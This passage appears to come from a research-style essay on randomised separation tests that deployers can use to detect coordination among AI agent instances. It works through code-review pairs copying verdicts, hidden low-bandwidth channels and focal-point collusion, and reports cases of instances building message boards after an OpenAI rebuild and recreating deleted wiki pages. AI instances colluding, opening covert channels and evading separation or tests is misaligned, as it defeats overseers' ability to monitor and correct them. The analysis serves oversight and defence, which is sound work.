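The method guarantees the 100%, because the researchers replaced the agents' behaviour with the same neutral runs they used as the target. For agents sending messages, the researchers also replaced the instruction to collude, so the fall in low bids doesn't measure the effect of the message alone. Each row averages eight set-ups, each with one random starting point and two auction items.

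More surprisingly, the general instruction greatly reduced low bidding but barely moved the receivers back towards their usual behaviour. A company that counted only low bids might have concluded that the agents were bidding normally again.

### When the evidence alone justifies separation

Separating the instances can be worthwhile for the evidence it provides, even when the harm it prevents doesn't justify the cost. Suppose the probability of copying is 4.3%, and copying would cause $500,000 of harm a week. Separating all the reviewers costs $20,000 a week and prevents about $15,000 of expected harm, so the company should leave them connected if protection is the only benefit.

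Separating half the pairs for ten and a half days costs $15,000 and averts about $11,300 of expected harm, for a net cost of about $3,700. Suppose the company then separates every pair if the result puts the probability of copying above 5.7%, the point at which separation becomes worth its cost. The probability exceeds 5.7% if the separated pairs jointly miss 32 or fewer of the 750 faults.

If reviewers are copying, the test has about a 98% chance of leading the company to separate them, which saves $330,000 a week after costs. If they aren't, the company has about a 2% chance of separating them needlessly. The test saves an expected $13,400 for each week the decision stands, so it recovers its cost in about two days.

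When the suspicion is weaker, the decision has to stand for longer to justify the test. At a probability of 0.5%, it would have to stand for about ten weeks. The company might reasonably wait for another sign first, especially if it plans to replace the model soon.

### The cost of leaving a comparison group exposed

When separating the reviewers is already worthwhile as protection, a randomised test leaves some of them exposed by keeping them connected. At a 25% chance of copying, separating the whole fleet saves an expected $67,500 a week, so leaving half of the pairs connected for ten and a half days costs about $50,600. The company's customers may bear much of that cost.

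Researchers faced a much more serious version of this conflict when they tested an Ebola vaccine in Guinea. *The ring vaccination trial* explains that they formed a "ring" of people around each new patient, then randomly assigned each ring to immediate or delayed vaccination. Giving the comparison group a placebo or an unrelated vaccine was unacceptable in Guinea because it would have left vulnerable people unprotected when a potentially effective vaccine was available.

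According to *Alternative approaches to phase III clinical trials for vaccine efficacy and licensure*, the delay was 21 days. Among people vaccinated immediately, no cases occurred after day 10. In the delayed group, ten people in four clusters fell ill. The trial missed its designers' chosen statistical threshold, but several analyses pointed to substantial protection. The delay was acceptable because no safe and effective licensed vaccine existed at the time, but delaying a vaccine already known to work would be unethical.

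*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* argues more generally that researchers can't justify withholding a treatment just to measure its effect if they have no real doubt that it is beneficial. The code-review company may be unsure whether its reviewers are copying, but at 25% it has little doubt that separating them is the better choice. It should leave pairs connected only if the evidence is worth the added risk and the possible harm is limited. Nobody should keep a comparison group connected if the instances might be attacking another company's servers.

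The company could cut the expected loss from $50,600 to about $20,300 by leaving only 20 pairs connected as the comparison group and giving them more of the planted faults. Each pair would then contribute more of the results, so differences between pairs would affect those results more.

The company could also have the connected pairs review only old changes with planted faults, so that none of their mistakes reached customers. But to keep the usual mix, it would need about 13 ordinary changes for every planted fault. Reviewing 750 faults would take the entire fleet about five days.

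#### Replaying saved reviews

Unlike vaccine researchers, a company using language models can rerun the same decision under different conditions. Kaur and colleagues did this in their matched neutral runs. If the code-review company saved its reviewers' contexts, it could separate the whole fleet immediately and run the test on copies of past reviews.

Staff could start with the 60 planted faults that both reviewers missed in the latest week. For each fault, they would rerun the reviewer that finished second, with the same model and prompt but without its partner's verdict. If copying caused the rise, about 43 of the 60 misses came from copied verdicts, and the second reviewer should miss only about 13 of those again. It should also miss about 14 of the other 17, mostly because of old blind spots, for a total of about 27. If the update caused the rise, the reviewer should miss about 58 of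 the 60 again.

Staff should also rerun the reviews with the verdicts left in, because a model's answers vary from run to run. If the second reviewer usually misses the fault when it can see the verdict and often finds it when it can't, the verdict is influencing its review. The comparison might take a few hours and would put no customer at risk.

Replaying works well here because a review depends mostly on text that the company can save. Replaying would be much harder for instances that had spent days exchanging messages and changing other systems, since staff would have to recreate how everyone else responded. The company could instead separate all of those instances at once and compare their behavior before and after, though this would give weaker evidence.

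## When does a separation test give the wrong answer?

The separation test assumes that taking away the notes would stop any copying. If that were certain, and the separated reviewers jointly missed 45 of their 750 planted faults, just as the connected pairs do, the probability of copying would fall from 25% to below 0.01%. But if there is a 20% chance that reviewers who copy verdicts could carry on without the notes, a result of 45 is only about five times less likely with copying than without it, and the probability of copying falls only to 6.3%.

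If *u* is the chance that coordination would survive the separation, and *LR* is the likelihood ratio that a perfect separation would give, the real ratio is

(1 − *u*) × *LR* + *u*

This never falls below *u*, no matter how many faults the company plants. Once the test is reasonably large, staff will learn more by looking for other channels than by extending it.

### When coordination survives separation

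A hidden channel can be very small. Each verdict is either "approve" or "object", so one reviewer in each pair could pass on its verdicts for all 2,000 changes a day in 250 bytes. Copies of a model may also understand each other from very short messages. Wijk and colleagues noticed that instances in the July attack immediately understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own, perhaps because the instances were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Besides using the main board, those instances found several other ways to leave messages in the package store and exchanged files on outside services.

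The company could look for hidden channels by giving each reviewer a different random code and searching its partner's work for that code. It could also ask a few test instances to try to pass codes to each other. If they succeed, the separation is incomplete, and if they fail, *u* is lower but not zero.

Instances may also have shared a plan before anyone separated them. On 9 July, the instance that started the main board sent its successor a file of findings and projects. If the board had been closed an hour later, the successor would still have had the file's contents. Similarly, reviewers who lose the notes could still have a partner's advice in their contexts. The company should therefore restart the separated reviewers with fresh contexts, and do the same for the connected ones so that the groups stay comparable.

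A restart doesn't remove habits that training put into the weights. To check for those, the company could give the same tasks to a version of the model from before the channel existed. A difference in behavior between the versions would show that something in the later training had an effect, but not necessarily that it taught the model to coordinate.

#### Coordination without messages

The economist Thomas Schelling described the best-known examples of focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not talk beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

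Reviewers could find a focal point in their work. Suppose they don't have time to read long changes in full. If each skips a random part, they will rarely miss the same fault. But if the company scores pairs on how often they agree, each might skip the last file because it expects its partner to do so. They would then miss the same faults more often, and removing the notes would make no difference.

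Language models are good enough at coordinating without communication for this to be a practical concern. In the matching experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, there was no communication channel for a separation test to cut.

Pricing programs can coordinate by watching each other's prices. Idowu and colleagues call this tacit collusion, in which firms observe and match each other's moves without direct communication. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues tested what kept prices high in their simulations by forcing one program to cut its price. Its rival cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to high prices. The threat of a price war kept prices high by making undercutting unprofitable.

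A deployer could use the same method by changing one instance's behaviour and watching whether the others respond. It could also hide past prices or keep changing which instances face each other. These measures should weaken coordination that depends on retaliation, but they would do little against coordination around a focal point, which doesn't depend on past interactions.

Competition authorities have used similar remedies. In a container shipping case, the European Commission made companies stop announcing planned price rises because the announcements could serve as signals. Idowu and colleagues also describe the French mobile market, where three operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth entered in 2012 and forced them to respond. Adding a different model to a group of instances might disrupt a shared convention in the same way, but the new model might instead learn to follow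 it.

For the reviewers, the company could vary the notes and the agreement score separately. For each cause, the table shows the expected joint misses per 1,000 planted faults if that cause alone accounts for the whole rise.

| Cause | Notes and score | Score only | Notes only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying verdicts from the notes | 60 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Silent convention encouraged by the score | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
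| Model update | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

With 750 faults in each of the four groups, the test would take three weeks at the current rate. It could still miss a convention that reviewers keep following out of habit after the score is removed, because the habit would look like an effect of the update. The company could check for this by having some reviewers work alone and telling them they have no partner. If a reviewer reads the last file only when it has no partner, it is adjusting to what it expects a partner to do.

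### OpenAI's July rebuild as an accidental experiment

When OpenAI replaced its package store on 6 July, it erased the messages on the first board, so the rebuild worked as an unplanned separation. Instances were leaving each other messages again by the afternoon of 8 July. They were plainly coordinating on the new board, whatever had led them to create it, but someone who knew only that the pattern had returned might have concluded that a common cause explained everything.

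The timing could also have misled an observer. No messages appeared on the board on 7 July, but OpenAI restarted its tests only that day, and the earliest run that Wijk and colleagues examined from this period began at about 21:00 UTC. OpenAI dates the first new message to 16:01 the next day, about 19 hours after that run began. Anyone who declared success after half a day of testing would have been wrong. A separation test has to give instances enough working time to find another channel, and hours when few of them are running shouldn't count.

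The new board then grew quickly. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 instances had posted 1,188 messages.

This is good evidence that the instances did not need the old messages or the shared login that OpenAI had withdrawn. The new board worked without a login. The instance that started the main board did not know that others had set up a smaller one about five hours earlier, so the idea occurred to instances more than once. But OpenAI had trained the research model while the first board was in use, so these discoveries were not independent.

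It is harder to tell whether that training caused the new board. The instance that started the board had spent seven hours testing what it could do in the store, had concluded that its task was impossible, and had noticed that many other instances were using the same store. An instance with no experience of message boards might have had the same idea in the same position. OpenAI's view that the earlier experience helped is plausible, but the rebuild provides no comparison that could confirm it.

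Too much else had changed. Besides clearing the store, OpenAI had tightened access to it in several ways, then launched tens of thousands of instances, some with enough computing budget to run for days. To separate the effects of training from those of the tasks, OpenAI could run two versions of the model, from before and after the first board appeared, in a sealed copy of the store. Half the instances of each version would get solvable tasks and half impossible ones. If only the later version built boards, training would be the likely cause. If both versions built them only when their tasks were impossible, the tasks would matter more.

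### When the pattern disappears without coordination

A fall in joint misses can also mislead. If *v* is the chance that separation would produce the same fall without any coordination, the likelihood ratio after a fall can't exceed 1/*v*. With *v* at 10%, the result of 24 joint misses has a likelihood ratio of about 10, not 480. It would raise the probability of copying from 4.3% to 31%, rather than to 96%.

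#### Losing the notes changes the work

Reviewers without notes work more slowly and may read the code more carefully, and they no longer see misleading notes. Either change could reduce joint misses even if nobody had copied a verdict.

The individual miss rate can help distinguish these explanations. If copying caused the rise, the individual rate should stay at 10% when copying stops. If the update caused the rise, and careful reading shrinks the model's blind spots from 5.8% of faults to 2.8%, joint misses would fall to 3% and the individual rate to about 7%. The test has roughly a two in three chance of detecting a difference that large between the groups, so an unchanged individual rate is useful evidence of copying but not proof. Keeping the notes and removing only the verdicts is a more direct check.

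#### Crediting the wrong change

Hugging Face locked out the remaining instances on 13 July, and messages on their main board dropped sharply towards the end of that day. But activity had peaked on 11 July, and by early on 12 July, the eleven instances that the investigators' AI tools had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped running. Comparing the days before and after the lock-out would overstate its effect, because the decline had started much earlier.

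A randomly chosen comparison group protects against this. If separating every instance is the only safe option, staff should at least keep a dated record of all other changes, including changes in the number of instances running. They can then count messages per running instance, a figure that won't fall just because half the runs have ended.

#### Returning to normal after an unlucky week

Suppose each pair reviews ten planted faults a week, and the company separates only the pairs with the worst results. At a joint miss rate of 6%, about 12 of the 100 pairs will miss two or more by chance, and their average rate will be about 22%. If the update caused the rise, those pairs should return to about 6% the next week, whether or not they have the notes. Separation would appear to have removed nearly three quarters of their joint misses.

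Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The company can avoid it by choosing at random which pairs to separate. If it has already separated the worst pairs, it can compare them with equally bad pairs that kept the notes, or use only results from before the week that made the separated pairs look suspicious.

#### Noticing the test

Instances can also react to the interruption itself. On 13 July, one instance found that it had lost access to Hugging Face and told the others on the board. Another took the failure for an overloaded service and decided to wait. A waiting instance leaves few traces, so it can look as though it has given up.

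Reviewers that lose their notes might infer that somebody is checking their work and become more careful. The company could reduce this risk by giving the separated reviewers a private store that looks the same as the shared one, as Abrahamsson and colleagues did. It could also tell both groups only that the store is a place for notes. Separating reviewers routinely, at random times, would make any single separation less informative to them.

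### Did deleting pages stop the wiki agents?

The moderator of the German wiki ran something like a separation test when he began deleting the pages that agents were using to pass on answers. Murtuza, whose permutation test had mostly picked up agents editing their own pages, also matched 3,969 of these deletions to pages with an edit history and compared the seven days before each deletion with the seven days after. Pages had 0.599 fewer edits on average in the second week. The p-value was about 10⁻¹⁰⁷, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Murtuza takes the result to mean that deletion suppressed activity more often than it provoked it.

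That may be partly right, but the comparison includes no pages that the moderator left alone. Many pages would have gone quiet anyway. Apart from the front page, they averaged fewer than three edits each, and every page an agent creates has at least one edit in its first week because creating it counts as an edit.

The agents may also have stopped for reasons unrelated to the moderator, such as reaching the end of their runs. If agents edited a page shortly before they left and the moderator deleted it a few days later, Murtuza's analysis would count this as a fall in editing, even though almost no agents were left to edit the page.

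Many deletions seem to have come that late. According to a second-hand account on the website eChai, the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day for five days while agents created about 400 a day, and then spent five weeks clearing up the rest. On those figures, only about a tenth of the 5,217 deletions in the data happened during the busiest days. Most of the channel also stayed open, because the agents were creating pages four times as fast as he deleted them.

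Murtuza's figures support part of this account. Of the 13,692 edits, 413 (about 3%) came within a week after a deletion of the same page. That is roughly 0.1 per matched deletion, which implies about 0.7 edits in the week before. With an average of 0.7, at most about 70% of the deletions can have removed pages edited that week, so about 30% or more removed pages that nobody had edited. Deleting those inactive pages can't have suppressed much editing. The estimate is rough because one edit can follow several deletions.

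Some of the activity moved after the deletions. A Reuters report carried by Euronext says that agents responded by creating backup pages. Murtuza found 62 edits, by 53 agent identities, that recreated something the moderator had deleted. That is a small number compared with the deletions, but the data include only the first time someone recreated a page and may not include copies under new titles.

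Agents from the same group also used other websites. Cormac Slade Byrd, one of the investigators, told Fortune (2026) that the agents had tried "a variety of venues", with signs of activity before and after the period in the original report. Because some of this activity came before that period, the deletions can't explain all of it, and nobody has shown that the deletions drove agents from the wiki to other sites.

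Deletion probably ended activity on some pages and moved it to others. The 0.6 figure combines both effects and also includes pages where activity had already stopped or would have stopped anyway, so it can't be used to estimate how well deletion worked.

The same data may allow a better analysis. One agent wrote that the clean-up "appears active alphabetically". If so, the moderator deleted pages in an order that had little to do with how busy they were, much as if he had staggered the deletions on purpose. Researchers could compare deleted pages with pages later in the alphabet on the same days, when the same number of agents was presumably running. They would have to leave out pages created after agents noticed the order, because agents could have chosen later titles to delay deletion. They should also count messages across the whole wiki, so that a message moved to a backup page isn't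 counted as lost.

### What to conclude from an ambiguous result

The code-review company can include both kinds of error in its calculation. The table uses a 20% chance that copying would continue despite the separation and a 10% chance that joint misses would fall just as much even if there had been no copying.

| Result in 750 separated reviews | Probability of copying before the test | After a perfect test | After a realistic test |
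|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to 24 joint misses | 4.3% | 96% | 26% |
| Falls to 24 joint misses | 25% | 99% | 72% |
| Stays at 45 joint misses | 4.3% | Below 0.01% | 1.0% |
| Stays at 45 joint misses | 25% | Below 0.01% | 6.9% |

The 20% and 10% are guesses, but a company that leaves them out is assuming both are zero. It should estimate them before the test, because afterwards staff may be tempted to blame any result they dislike on a flaw in the test.

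The company does not always need to know the cause to choose a response. If joint misses fall, it should leave the notes disconnected or remove whatever was misleading in them, even if the reviewers weren't copying. A 72% probability of copying doesn't mean that the company should pause the reviewers, because the earlier threshold of 64% assumed that separation would prevent only 70% of the harm, and the test suggests that it prevents nearly all of it. The cause still matters when the company decides whether to trust the same model with another shared store.

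If joint misses stay the same, the probability of copying is 6.9%, slightly above the 5.7% at which separation would normally be worth its cost. But almost all of that 6.9% comes from the possibility that reviewers are copying through some other channel, so keeping the notes disconnected would cost $20,000 a week and achieve very little. The company should reconnect the notes and spend the money on looking for another channel. It could also pair its reviewers with a different model, which should help if the update is causing the joint misses.

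An intermediate result, such as 34 joint misses, has several possible explanations. Copying and the update might each have caused half the rise, or copying might have caused all of it and half the verdicts might now be shared another way. The company can investigate by closing other possible channels, such as comments on the code, one at a time in a random half of the separated pairs. If joint misses fall further in those pairs, that suggests the channel was carrying verdicts. If closing several channels changes nothing, the update becomes the better explanation for the remaining misses.

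Meanwhile, the company should keep the separation that produced the partial improvement. Preventing half of the harm from copying is worth about $250,000 a week, far more than slower reviews cost.

A deployer should run fewer tests before acting if the instances could do serious or irreversible harm, because each new round gives coordinating instances more time to find another channel, as OpenAI's instances did within a day of restarting. If the first test is ambiguous and the instances can reach customers' data or other companies' systems, the deployer should pause them and continue the investigation using saved records.
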